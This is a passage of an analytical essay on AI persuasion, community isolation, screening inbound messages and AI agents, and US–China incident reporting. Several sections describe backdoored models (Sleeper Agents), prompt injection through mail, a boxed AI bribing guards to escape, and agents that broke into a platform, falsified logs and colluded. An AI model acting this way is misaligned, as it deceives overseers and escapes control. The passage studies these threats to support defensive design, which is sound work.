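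Many conversations might have a larger lasting effect than one. If the 1.9 points that remain after each conversation simply added up, ten conversations would leave a person 19 points from where they started, which is more than the immediate effect of a single conversation. Nobody has tested whether the effects add up this way, and people may well get used to the arguments or stop listening. Until someone tests it, a community worried about persuasion should pay more attention to how often its members talk to an outside AI than to whether they have ever done so.

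The participants also differed from the people Shlegeris has in mind. They had volunteered for paid surveys, and the first three experiments covered ten questions of British policy. After talking to the AI, 48 per cent of those who had initially opposed its position supported it. Members of a congregation would probably not give up their religion as easily. All the persuaders were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. Members of a close community have parents, neighbours and ministers to argue the other side.

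Leaders who want to keep a community closed can instruct an AI to defend the faith as easily as an outsider can instruct one to attack it, and they have their members' attention every day. So the experiments support both parts of Shlegeris's argument, that outside contact becomes more dangerous and that leaders get better tools to resist it. They don't show which effect is larger.

### AI that nobody has told to persuade

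Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to change people's minds. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, examined what happens without that instruction. They asked 4,088 Americans to discuss policy proposals, 65 in all, with one of six popular models. The only standing instruction to the model was to keep its name and maker secret. (Hewitt also worked on the persuasion experiments, so the two studies are not wholly independent.)

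To judge whether the influence was good or bad, they compared it with deliberative polls. Organisers of these polls survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing material. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other, and then the organisers survey them again. People who disagree about a policy, such as tax, can still agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind. Four such polls between 2019 and 2023 had covered the same proposals.

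After a chat with AI, opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls. A match this close would arise by chance about 2 times in 100 for the political proposals and about once in 100 for a set of proposals about chatbots. A control group that talked to the AI about travel showed no such match. All six models had similar effects, although people found some much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

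This is reassuring for a community that fears any contact with AI. An ordinary chatbot that gives information when asked seems to influence people much as a well-run public discussion would. But the two match only in the average direction of change, and Hewitt and colleagues point out that AI may reach the same result by a different mechanism. The participants were also all Americans. A community that doesn't accept open debate as the right way to settle a religious question would also reject public discussion as the standard for judging AI's influence.

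The deliberative polls had brought people's opinions closer together and narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. Talking to AI did not change that gap, and opinions overall spread out slightly, though not clearly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear, but they did not confirm this. If they are right, two communities that each consult their own AI could grow further apart without anyone intending it, because their members would not have to listen to opponents.

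### Whether AI makes isolation tighter

AI can make isolation easier. It already writes lessons and stories to order, and software can read messages that no parent would have time to read. But the evidence so far is against Shlegeris's prediction that the gaps in a community's controls will disappear. In Bnei Brak, the strictest available filter failed within minutes when a tester argued with the chatbot behind it. Later filters will be better, but so will the systems that people use to get round them, and one successful method can spread to everyone.

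A closed community would probably also have to build its guardian on a model trained by outsiders. Every new version could bring in some of the attitudes the community wants to keep out, but without new versions the guardian would fall behind the AI systems outside. A single congregation therefore seems unlikely to achieve a perfect barrier, though a rich state that could afford to train its own model might come closer.

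Isolation would become cheaper only if governments share out the wealth from AI, as Shlegeris assumes. Members of the enclave would then no longer need jobs outside it, but they would need the payments. A government could attach conditions to those payments, so the enclave would be more dependent on politics. If governments shared out nothing, isolation would stay as expensive as it is now, and the enclave's children would have a strong reason to leave.

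Some people think members would open the community themselves, because careful reflection would make them want their beliefs to follow the evidence, and a wise AI adviser would help them. Shlegeris replies that most people, if forced to choose, will keep a belief that is central to who they are and drop the principle that threatens it. On this view, a devout Christian who is told by a very intelligent AI that his faith is mistaken will look for another AI. This is a plausible guess about psychology, but the persuasion experiments don't test it, since they covered ten policy questions and few people build their identity on any of those.

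### Whether an enclave could last a thousand years

A small yearly chance of opening up adds up to a large one over a millennium. If a community has a 1 per cent chance each year of abandoning its isolation, its chance of staying closed for 1,000 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, its chance of staying closed is 37 per cent, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 90 per cent. To last until the year 3000, an enclave would have to be more stable than almost any institution in history. Its elders could quarrel, lose interest or change their minds, and living for centuries would give them more time to do so.

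But the world may contain many enclaves, and those that last will mostly be the ones least likely to open. Imagine 1,000 enclaves, of which 900 have a 1 per cent chance of opening each year and 100 have a 0.1 per cent chance. After 1,000 years, about 37 of the 100 would remain closed, and probably none of the 900. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a similar process for ideas. Religions and political movements that try hard to spread and to keep their members tend to grow, but today children and converts pick up their beliefs imperfectly. Persuasive AI could pass beliefs on more exactly, which would favour the most aggressive movements even more.

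So Shlegeris's argument works better as a claim that some communities will stay closed for a very long time than as a prediction about closed communities in general. Its weakest point is that it depends on immortality. Without immortality, leaders would have to pass their beliefs to each new generation. AI tutors might help, but the children would still have to be convinced.

### Letting AI compete while people think

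Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more hopeful use of the same protection in *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021). He uses "deliberation" to mean working out what we want by thinking, learning from each other and settling disagreements, and "competition" to mean making money, running campaigns and fighting wars. Competition pushes people to adopt whatever beliefs help them win, and to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first. Christiano wants people to be able to take their time deciding what they value without losing everything to faster rivals.

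Everyone could stop competing until they had finished thinking. They would have to halt economic growth as well as war, because growth can give one side a lasting advantage. Christiano thinks this is too much to ask, at least for now. He would let competition continue but keep it from affecting what people decide.

In his example, two people, Alice and Bob, each give an AI system the job of earning money, fighting if necessary and keeping its owner safe. The systems compete at full speed while Alice and Bob think and talk at a human pace. Once Alice and Bob know what they want, they tell the systems how to use the wealth and influence the systems have gained. The arrangement isolates the owners from the effects of competition. Christiano hopes they will use this safety to grow and change, whereas Shlegeris fears they will use it to avoid changing.

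Relying on AI systems for protection works only if they do what their owners want and are strong enough to protect them. If the systems pursue goals of their own, relying on them makes things worse. An owner would have to back whichever system competes best, and that system might end up competing with the owner. Society's values would then come from whatever goals the most capable AI systems happened to have.

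Delay can also make the two owners less likely to reach an agreement. Before either knows whose AI will do better, both have good reason to agree to treat each other well. If they talk slowly while their systems compete quickly, one owner may become far more powerful before they reach an agreement, and may no longer see the need for one. Communities that expect to deal with each other through AI have the same reason to settle their terms early.

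### Why persuasion breaks the arrangement

Christiano acknowledges that persuasion belongs on both sides of his division. Alice needs to talk to Bob to learn things he knows and she doesn't, and to settle their disagreements. But every conversation also lets him leave out inconvenient facts, play on her fears or mislead her. An AI shield that blocked all of this would also have to block much of what makes the conversation useful.

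The shield doesn't remove the pressure to compete. If Bob gets a smarter adviser, he may be able to manipulate Alice, so she has a reason to get one too, sooner than she would like and perhaps before she can trust it. A reader of Christiano's essay added that if an AI does whatever its owner intends, others have a reason to try to change those intentions. Bob's system could get around Alice's system by influencing what she asks it to do.

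Christiano saw two main ways to reduce the problem, and was satisfied with neither.

Christiano first suggested that Alice and Bob could split up and think separately, possibly for a very long time. They might still deal with each other but would not really learn from each other. By the time they want to meet again, either may have become hostile and may be hiding it, so neither can safely assume the other is speaking in good faith. Christiano mentions some exotic remedies, such as revealing the details of one's history to the other side. Isolation protects Alice's thinking while it lasts, but it also removes the everyday contact that could have helped her judge whether to trust Bob.

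They could instead agree not to manipulate each other and not to race for smarter advisers. Whole societies could adopt such norms, or divide into communities that each set their own. But someone would have to define manipulation, and the persuasion experiments show how hard that would be. The AI's most effective method was to offer a lot of relevant information, and people could barely tell the true claims from the false. A rule against lying would prohibit some of this manipulation but still allow a one-sided selection of true facts.

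### Whether people think well without rivals

Christiano himself found the idea of removing competition frightening, because competition now corrects mistakes. He imagined a community that reasons so poorly that it keeps getting the facts wrong. Today, communities with more accurate beliefs would gradually overtake it. But if an AI system protected the community's wealth forever, the community could devote vast resources to a project that nobody sensible would want. He still thought decoupling was worthwhile on balance.

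Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about these problems, replied in the comments that the danger was much greater. He suspected that hardly anyone knows how to deliberate well without competitive pressure. In his account, modern standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because Europeans conquered other societies, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest and become as rich as Europe. Without such pressure, standards might drift at random, like clothing fashions, because people also use their beliefs to signal which group they belong to. New technology could also disrupt these standards, as he thought cable news and social media already had.

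Christiano answered that he saw little evidence of permanent decline. He said violence or insecure property had been essential to many of the historical cases he knew of, and his plan would protect people from both. Dai accepted that he couldn't prove the decline would be permanent, but said he was watching standards fall around him. He said people in local policy debates judged arguments by the speaker's race and sex, and several people close to him were certain that the 2020 American presidential election had been stolen. He couldn't change their minds.

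Dai thought bad deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10 per cent would be lost to failures that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 per cent to failures that are harder to avoid. Competition might prevent perhaps half of the first loss but little of the second, so on his figures removing competition would sacrifice about 5 per cent of the total value.

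These are judgements. Neither man offered a calculation, and there is no unit for measuring the value of the future. The gap mostly reflects how likely each thinks people are to recover from bad ideas. Dai asked what would make them recover.

Dai's examples of decline are weaker evidence than they may seem. The United States in 2020 had fierce competition between parties, companies and universities, so the examples can't show what happens when competition stops. Tokugawa Japan comes closer to a test. Its weapons and manufacturing methods stagnated, as Dai would predict, but its scholars of Dutch medicine corrected their understanding of anatomy without any rival country forcing them to.

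Christiano shared part of Dai's worry. He thought most of the avoidable 10 per cent would come from people locking in a mistaken view, and called this one of his largest concerns about AI once the systems do what people want. He leaned towards restricting some kinds of binding commitment that AI would make possible. Under such a restriction, a congregation could tell its AI to defend its faith this year, but might not be able to order it to do so for ever and ignore any later change of mind.

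### When mistrust stops useful knowledge

Another reader of the essay raised a danger that would exist even if everyone were open-minded. If persuasion became powerful enough, Alice couldn't tell whether Bob, or the AI that speaks for him, was reasoning honestly or manipulating her. Small groups whose members trust each other could still think well together, but nobody outside would dare to listen to what they had learned.

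A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Let *q* be the chance that a message from outside is manipulative, *b* the benefit of an honest message and *h* the harm of a manipulative one. A community that cannot tell them apart gains from listening only if

(1 − *q*) × *b* > *q* × *h*

If 1 message in 10 from outsiders is manipulative, the community should listen as long as a manipulative message does less than nine times as much harm as an honest one does good. Most of what outsiders say today is well within that limit. If better AI made the harm 20 times the benefit, the community would do better to refuse all messages, even though 9 in 10 were honest and useful. Listening would be worthwhile again only if fewer than 1 message in 21 were manipulative.

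A medical discovery could fail to spread in this way. Suppose an isolated community finds that a common treatment does harm, and its AI writes a clear, well-sourced explanation for the neighbours. The neighbours can't quickly tell it from an attempt to frighten them away from a good medicine. A more convincing explanation wouldn't help, because a skilled manipulator would send one too. They would need evidence they could check themselves, such as patient records or a trial they could repeat. In many disagreements about how to live, there is no such evidence.

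Present evidence does not justify refusing everything from outside. The measured effects of a single conversation with an AI mostly fade within months, and ordinary chatbots seem to inform people more than they mislead them. The case for refusal would be stronger if repeated conversations proved to have lasting effects, or if outsiders began to aim persuasive AI at a particular community. A community's leaders could watch for both by regularly asking members how much they talk to outside AI systems and how their views have changed.

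## Setting rules for exchange between communities

A community that refuses every message from outside also loses access to new medicines, software repairs and warnings of approaching disease. Most communities will want at least some of these, so they need rules for what to let in. Such rules work best if they depend on what each item can do once it arrives. For example, an AI agent can spend people's money, while a table of rainfall figures from the same neighbour can only mislead them.

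### Sorting traffic by what it can do on arrival

| Traffic | What it can do | What a gatekeeper can check | A reasonable starting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, such as prices or weather readings | Mislead whoever relies on it | The sender; whether each value has the right format and range; whether a second source agrees | Accept it automatically in a fixed format |
| Text for people | Inform, persuade or deceive its readers | The sender; some of the factual claims | Deliver it with the sender's name |
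| Software | Anything the computer permits | The sender; part of the code; its behaviour in a test | Wait, test it, then run it with few permissions |
| Model weights | Whatever users ask, plus any hidden behaviour its maker trained into it | Whether the file is the one the maker released; the model's answers in tests | Run it on machines with no outside connection |
| Agents that act | Make deals, change files and contact others, faster than people can follow | Who is responsible for the agent; what it may touch; a log of what it did | Let it make requests that the community's own systems carry out |

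A gatekeeper can check where a message came from by requiring a digital signature, a code that the sender computes from the message with a secret key. Anybody can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key approved this exact message, but that person may be dishonest or may have stolen the key.

Content is easiest to check when it is data in a fixed format. If a field should hold a temperature between −40 and 50 degrees, software can reject anything else, including prose or a hidden program, but it would still accept a false reading of 19 degrees. Limiting what a program is permitted to do helps even when nobody understands what it contains. For example, a translation program with no network connection can't send a spy the letters it translates.

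A waiting period lets other people discover a problem first, so it works only if some of them don't wait. If outsiders find half of the remaining malicious updates each week, a community that waits four weeks will install only 1 in 16 malicious updates. But legitimate fixes also arrive four weeks late, so the community should wait less for updates that fix known flaws.

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction, for example through an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Some nuclear power stations send readings out through one, so engineers elsewhere can monitor a reactor but cannot send it commands. A community can also use a diode to receive books and software. If a spying program gets in, it cannot send anything back through the diode, but it can still destroy files.

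The right class for a message also depends on who or what will read it. A letter to a farmer is text for a person, but if the farmer's AI assistant opens it first, a hidden instruction could take control of the assistant, so the letter is then more like software. A community whose members use such assistants should therefore allow the assistant that reads outside mail to summarise it, but not to send money or delete files.

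### What a filter does to honest senders

Text meant for people to read is the hardest class to screen, because a manipulative letter can look just like an honest one. Suppose a community receives a million messages, 100 of them manipulative, and its filter catches 99 per cent of the manipulative messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. It stops 99 manipulative messages, lets one through and flags 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged messages are manipulative. The classifiers that guard AI models also stop far more innocent messages than bad ones.

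When a classifier refuses customers, they at least know about it. If a gatekeeper silently discards a letter, the person waiting for it may conclude that nobody wrote, and neither side will appeal. The gatekeeper should therefore tell both the sender and the recipient that it is holding a message. Manipulators can also learn from these notices which wording failed, but without them about 10,000 mistakes would be impossible to correct.

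Someone then has to review the flagged messages. At five minutes each, that takes about 840 hours, so if a million messages is one day's traffic, the community needs 105 full-time reviewers. A second filter could reduce this work. If it is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, only 98 manipulative and about 100 honest messages will remain flagged. But two filters that learned from similar examples will tend to make the same mistakes, and an unusual dialect might confuse both.

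It may help more to judge senders instead of single messages. Suppose the million messages come from 50,000 people who each send 20, and five of these people wrote all the manipulative ones. An honest sender has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting three or more flags. If the gatekeeper investigates everyone with at least three, it will investigate the five manipulators and about 50 honest people. This again assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent, but an honest sender whose dialect confuses the filter would be flagged repeatedly.

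The filter is much more useful during an attack. If 10,000 of the million messages are manipulative, half of the messages it flags are manipulative. A community could therefore attach a warning to flagged messages in ordinary times and hold them back only during a known attack, with a fixed end date for the stricter rule.

False alarms also make it easier for a dishonest gatekeeper to hide censorship. If officials added 50 letters that criticise them to the roughly 10,000 flagged messages, the total would rise by half a per cent, and they could claim that any letter discovered there had been flagged by mistake. An outside auditor would have to read about 600 randomly chosen flagged messages to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50. So the auditor should choose the sample, and the gatekeeper should have to record a reason for every message it holds.

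### Whether anyone can certify a complex message

A filter is least reliable when the sender is far more capable than the filter's builders. In *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, Hippke and Learned (2018) consider the extreme case of a message from an alien civilisation and argue that nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty.

People could print a short text or a simple picture and study it on paper, so any harm would come from its meaning. A longer message would need a computer. If the sender had compressed it, people would have to run the sender's program to unpack it. Even reading a document written in TeX, the system scientists use to typeset equations, would mean running the sender's code, because TeX is a full programming language.

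Hippke and Learned think an isolated computer would not solve the problem. They imagine that the message contains an AI that offers to answer questions, and that a government runs it on a computer on the Moon with bombs ready to destroy it. The researchers have to talk to the AI to gain anything from the experiment. It might offer a cure for cancer in return for 10 per cent more computing power, or make a private offer to a guard whose daughter is dying. If news leaked out, part of the public might demand the AI's release. Hippke and Learned conclude that if the chance of escape in any period is above zero, the AI will get out eventually.

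That last step is too strong, because it assumes that the chance of escape doesn't keep shrinking. If the chance is 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, the total chance never reaches 2 per cent. The researchers could also end the experiment after a week.

The point about code is sounder, and it applies to human senders too. The mathematician Henry Rice proved in the 1950s that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever behave in some particular way. But a gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every possible program, because they can refuse whatever they cannot check and ask for something simpler.

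A community that distrusts a compressed file from a human neighbour can usually ask for a plain text version, question the people who wrote it and stop trading with them if they cheat. None of this works with aliens whose answer would take centuries to arrive. But human senders are more dangerous in another respect, because they know our languages, our fears and the software we run. Aliens who had never seen a human computer would find it hard to write a virus for one.

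The argument applies best to model weights. A small community that downloads a much stronger neighbour's model is in nearly the position of the researchers on the Moon, because nobody can work out a model's purposes by reading its billions of numbers. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A community could test such a model for months without ever entering the prompt that triggers the flaws.

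Hippke and Learned strongly encourage people to read an alien message rather than destroy it, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. They also advise humans who send messages into space to include only plain text, images and music in simple formats, and no code. Communities on Earth could likewise ask for everything in the simplest form that works. A printed method for making a vaccine, which local chemists can follow and test, is safer than a program that runs the laboratory's machines. But the method is safe only if the chemists understand it, and they may not if the neighbour's AI is far more advanced than their own.

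### When agents deal with each other

Two communities may want their AI agents to trade or share information directly, since agents can do in seconds what would take officials weeks. Testing each agent alone is not enough to make this safe, because groups of agents can fail through miscoordination, conflict or collusion (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Cooperative AI Foundation).

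Two villages might use AI agents to trade grain for diesel. The agents miscoordinate if both villages want a deal but the grain rots while each agent waits for the other to confirm it. They come into conflict if each threatens to cut off supplies to get a better price and neither backs down, perhaps before anyone in the villages notices. If both villages judge their agents by how many deals they close, the agents could collude by approving deals that leave the villagers worse off.

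Hammond and colleagues also describe conditions that make such failures more likely. Agents may have private information or be unable to make promises that others can trust. Connected agents can spread errors or attacks to each other, and a group may be able to do things no single member could.

During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, which cites Reuters. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. These agents all worked on one company's systems. If agents from two communities behaved like this, each side might blame the other, and neither could trust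 the agents' own records.

Each community should therefore keep its own log on a machine that no agent can alter. The agents can exchange offers in a fixed form, such as an amount, a price and a date, which leaves little room for hidden instructions. A person should approve any deal above a set value.

A limit on how often agents may contact each other also helps contain an attack. Suppose a hijacked agent writes to 20 others before someone shuts it down, and takes control of one in ten. Each hijacked agent takes over two more on average, so the attack grows. If every agent may contact only five others in that time, the average falls to 0.5 and the attack dies out. The limit also slows ordinary trade, but most orders, such as one village buying diesel from another, can probably wait an hour.

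### Earlier disputes over news and television

Governments argued about controlling information from other countries long before AI. In the 1970s, four Western news agencies supplied much of the foreign news that newspapers in poorer countries printed. Many governments in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries outside the Cold War alliances, complained that their people learned even about neighbouring countries from Western reporters. They demanded a "new world information and communication order". The Soviet Union supported them and wanted states to take responsibility for what their media published abroad. The United States, Britain and many Western press organisations defended the free flow of information because they feared that governments would use the demand for balance to justify censorship.

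UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, gave the dispute to a commission under Seán MacBride, an Irish lawyer and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Its report, *Many Voices, One World* (1980), tried to satisfy both sides. The commission agreed that the flow of news was badly unbalanced and wanted poorer countries to build up their own media. But it also called for an end to censorship and warned that licensing journalists could endanger their freedom.

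UNESCO's members welcomed the report that year and set up a programme to help developing countries train journalists and build media, though it never had much money. The compromise did not last. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984 and Britain a year later, both objecting to its politics and management as well as its media policy. In 1989 UNESCO adopted a new strategy that gave more weight to the free flow of information. Britain returned in 1997 and the United States in 2003.

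Satellite television caused a similar dispute. In 1972 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty that would require a country to get another's consent before broadcasting from space directly into homes there. The UN committee on outer space, which works by consensus, could not agree. On 10 December 1982 the General Assembly adopted a set of principles by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. A country that planned such a service was to notify the countries that would receive it, consult them if they asked, and begin only under an agreement with them.

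The Soviet bloc and most developing countries voted for the principles, and the United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan were among those against. The principles were not binding, and several of the countries best able to build the satellites had rejected them. During the 1990s, commercial channels reached homes across Asia and the Middle East, mostly without agreements of this kind. Governments instead tried to control what they could. China restricted private satellite dishes in 1993, and Iran banned them soon afterwards. In 1994 Rupert Murdoch, who wanted access to the Chinese market, removed the BBC's news channel from the signal that his company STAR TV sent to China.

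Prior agreement failed largely because the senders who had to ask for permission refused to join. It also gave each receiving government a veto over what its citizens could watch, which was the main Western objection. A duty to notify and consult restricts senders much less, so they have less reason to reject it. The principles exempted signals that spilled over a border by accident from this duty, leaving them to existing technical rules. With AI agents, however, a neighbour most needs to hear about accidental crossings.

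### The messages that should always get through

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government did not tell neighbouring countries. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. By September, governments that disagreed about much else had negotiated a convention that requires countries to report the nature, time and place of a nuclear accident to any state it might affect.

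A community should let warnings like this through even if it blocks nearly everything else. If ignoring a true warning does 1,000 times as much harm as acting on a false one, the community should act even when the warning has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. The same reasoning applies to news of a disease outbreak or a contaminated medicine, and to a call for help from someone inside. Members may also have a right to much more communication than this.

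Attackers will know that warnings get through. Telling people to install an urgent repair is one of the best ways to get them to install something malicious, so the gate should separate the warning from the repair. A warning can say which system failed, when, what signs to look for and whom to call, but it should contain no software and no instructions that an agent could carry out. The repair goes through the checks for software, with a shorter waiting period.

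Some warnings are information hazards because describing how an attack works can help someone repeat it. The sender can usually leave the method out of the warning and give the details only to people who need them. In the bird flu dispute, nobody had chosen those people in advance. Communities should therefore exchange the recipients' names and encryption keys before anything goes wrong.

AI accidents are harder to notice than a radioactive cloud, and often only whoever runs the AI can warn others. Sweden could measure the radiation from Chernobyl itself, but Australia learned about the agent in its Medicare portal only when OpenAI reported it.

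### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China are trying to set up a system for such warnings. In earlier talks, held in Switzerland in 2024, American officials wanted to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated the subject as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. They returned to the idea of an emergency channel in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed both governments.

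In September, China and the United States held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, as part of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Days later, around the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington, they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). They planned another dialogue by November.

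They still had to decide what would trigger an alert. Experts who spoke to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected both sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian breach would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

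A low threshold could produce so many alerts that officials stop reading them, while a high one might delay any warning until after the damage has occurred. The two governments could use both, with technical staff exchanging routine reports of every unauthorised entry and only severe cases going to senior officials. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that leaders should hear quickly about anything that affects nuclear command or similarly critical systems.

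The Chinese side seems to want detailed rules as well. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the November talks to cover which incidents count as serious, how soon each side must report them, what it must share and what happens if it doesn't. The account argues that without reports, nobody can build a record of cases and learn how the risks develop. Such a record would help even if no single alert prevented a disaster.

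These questions were still open in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next dialogue would cover ways to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That suggests the channel was not yet working. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

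Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication about the safety risks of AI, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting includes this, so others cannot easily hold either side to it.

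This meeting was separate from the AI dialogue. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the dialogue for 27 November. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) still described it in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* as due that month. Whether the delegations met on the 27th or reached any agreement remains unconfirmed.

Competition between the two countries could weaken the channel. On 16 November the American government restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, at the Institute for Security and Technology, argue for starting anyway in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026). Staff who have exchanged dozens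 of routine reports will find it easier to judge whether an alarming one is genuine.

Neither government can pass on a warning it has not received. Triolo told VOA that both would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, has proposed mandatory reporting like that in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Aviation also encourages people to admit mistakes. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules, and the regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An AI company that expects a fine or a ban for every report has a strong reason to stay quiet, as does a government that expects its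 rival to humiliate it publicly.

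## Deciding who may impose isolation and what people inside are owed

Designing a good system for controlling what enters and leaves a society does not give anyone the right to isolate its people. Each way of imposing isolation needs its own justification. A state can force it on citizens who object, a church can impose severe consequences on members who disobey, and outsiders can enforce it around people they have never spoken to.

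### The tests a government has to meet

Two United Nations treaties limit what a government may keep from its people. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". This protects a person who reads a foreign website as well as the person who wrote it. A government may restrict this freedom only on three conditions.

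- *Legality.* The restriction must be part of a law that people can read, and precise enough for them to know what it forbids.
- *Legitimate aim.* The law must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals. No other aim counts.
- *Necessity.* The restriction must be able to achieve its aim, nothing milder may be enough, and the harm it does must be in proportion to what it protects.

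The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets these conditions strictly in *General comment No. 34* (2011). A government must show a direct and immediate connection between the information and the threat. It can't give officials unlimited discretion over what to block, or base a restriction on religious or customary law. Restrictions on websites should generally cover specific content, because the Committee considers blanket bans on particular sites and systems incompatible with the treaty. A government can't restrict the freedom to hold an opinion at all, even in an emergency.

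Russia's list of permitted sites does badly on these tests. The Committee insists that restrictions on freedom must remain the exception, but a network that blocks every site until an official approves it makes restriction the rule. A short local shutdown during a drone attack would be easier to defend.

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights gives everyone the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020) interprets these benefits to include technology, scientific knowledge and the chance to take part in research. Governments may limit the right by law to promote the general welfare, but they must choose the least restrictive means that would work. There is a strong presumption against taking away access that people already have. A government that takes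 access away must restore it as soon as it can and make sure that disadvantaged people don't bear most of the loss.

The same committee accepts that governments may restrict unsafe products. It also endorses the precautionary principle, under which governments should act before the science is certain if a technology might threaten lives or do serious and irreversible harm. The committee applies it more readily to the use of a technology than to research. China has ratified this treaty but not the one on civil and political rights, while the United States has done the reverse.

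### Applying the tests to a ban on AI

Both comments are older than ChatGPT, so applying them to AI takes some judgement. A ban on a chatbot limits its users' right to receive information, whether or not the chatbot has any rights. Whether a ban passes the tests depends mainly on how narrow it is.

| Question | Blocking answers that help people make a pathogen | Banning every AI service |
|---|---|---|
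| Can people tell what the law forbids? | Fairly well, if it names the kinds of help | Poorly, since phones, cars and search engines contain AI |
| Does Article 19 allow the aim? | Yes: public health and national security | Perhaps: lost skills and dependence fit none of the listed aims well |
| Is there a direct link to the harm? | Yes, if tests show that the answers add to what people can find elsewhere | Only for some services and some users |
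| Would something milder work? | Probably not | Possibly: age limits, rules for schools or warnings |
| Who bears the burden? | A few researchers, who could apply for access | Everyone, including a blind man who has an AI read him his post |

A ban on a model that is dangerous even in a single copy can fail the necessity test if it leaks, however good its aim, because it then burdens everyone and protects hardly anyone. A leaky ban can still preserve people's skills, but that aim is harder to defend because adults who come to depend on a chatbot mostly harm themselves. A government defending either ban in court should have an estimate of the leak rate.

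Italy's brief block of ChatGPT came closer to being justified than a general ban on AI would, because it protected other people's privacy and applied to only one company. But it shut off the whole service, even for people who only wanted help with a recipe.

### The New Zealand border lottery

A New Zealand court applied similar tests to the quarantine that had let in so few infections. From April 2020 to February 2022, everyone who arrived, including citizens, had to stay in a government isolation facility. From November 2020 they also had to book a place before they travelled, and there were usually far too few rooms. New Zealand's Bill of Rights Act gives every citizen the right to enter the country, and the government may limit that right only by law and only if it can justify the limit "in a free and democratic society". Grounded Kiwis, a group formed to speak for New Zealanders stuck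 abroad, challenged the system as it worked between 1 September and 17 December 2021.

During that time the government released rooms through an online "virtual lobby", which randomly ordered everyone who logged in. On 20 September, 31,900 people queued for 3,200 rooms. Those who missed out got no priority in the next round. The odds improved from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 4 over the eight rounds up to 18 November. Someone who entered all eight would have had about a 24 per cent chance of getting nothing, assuming that each room went to one person and everybody had an equal chance.

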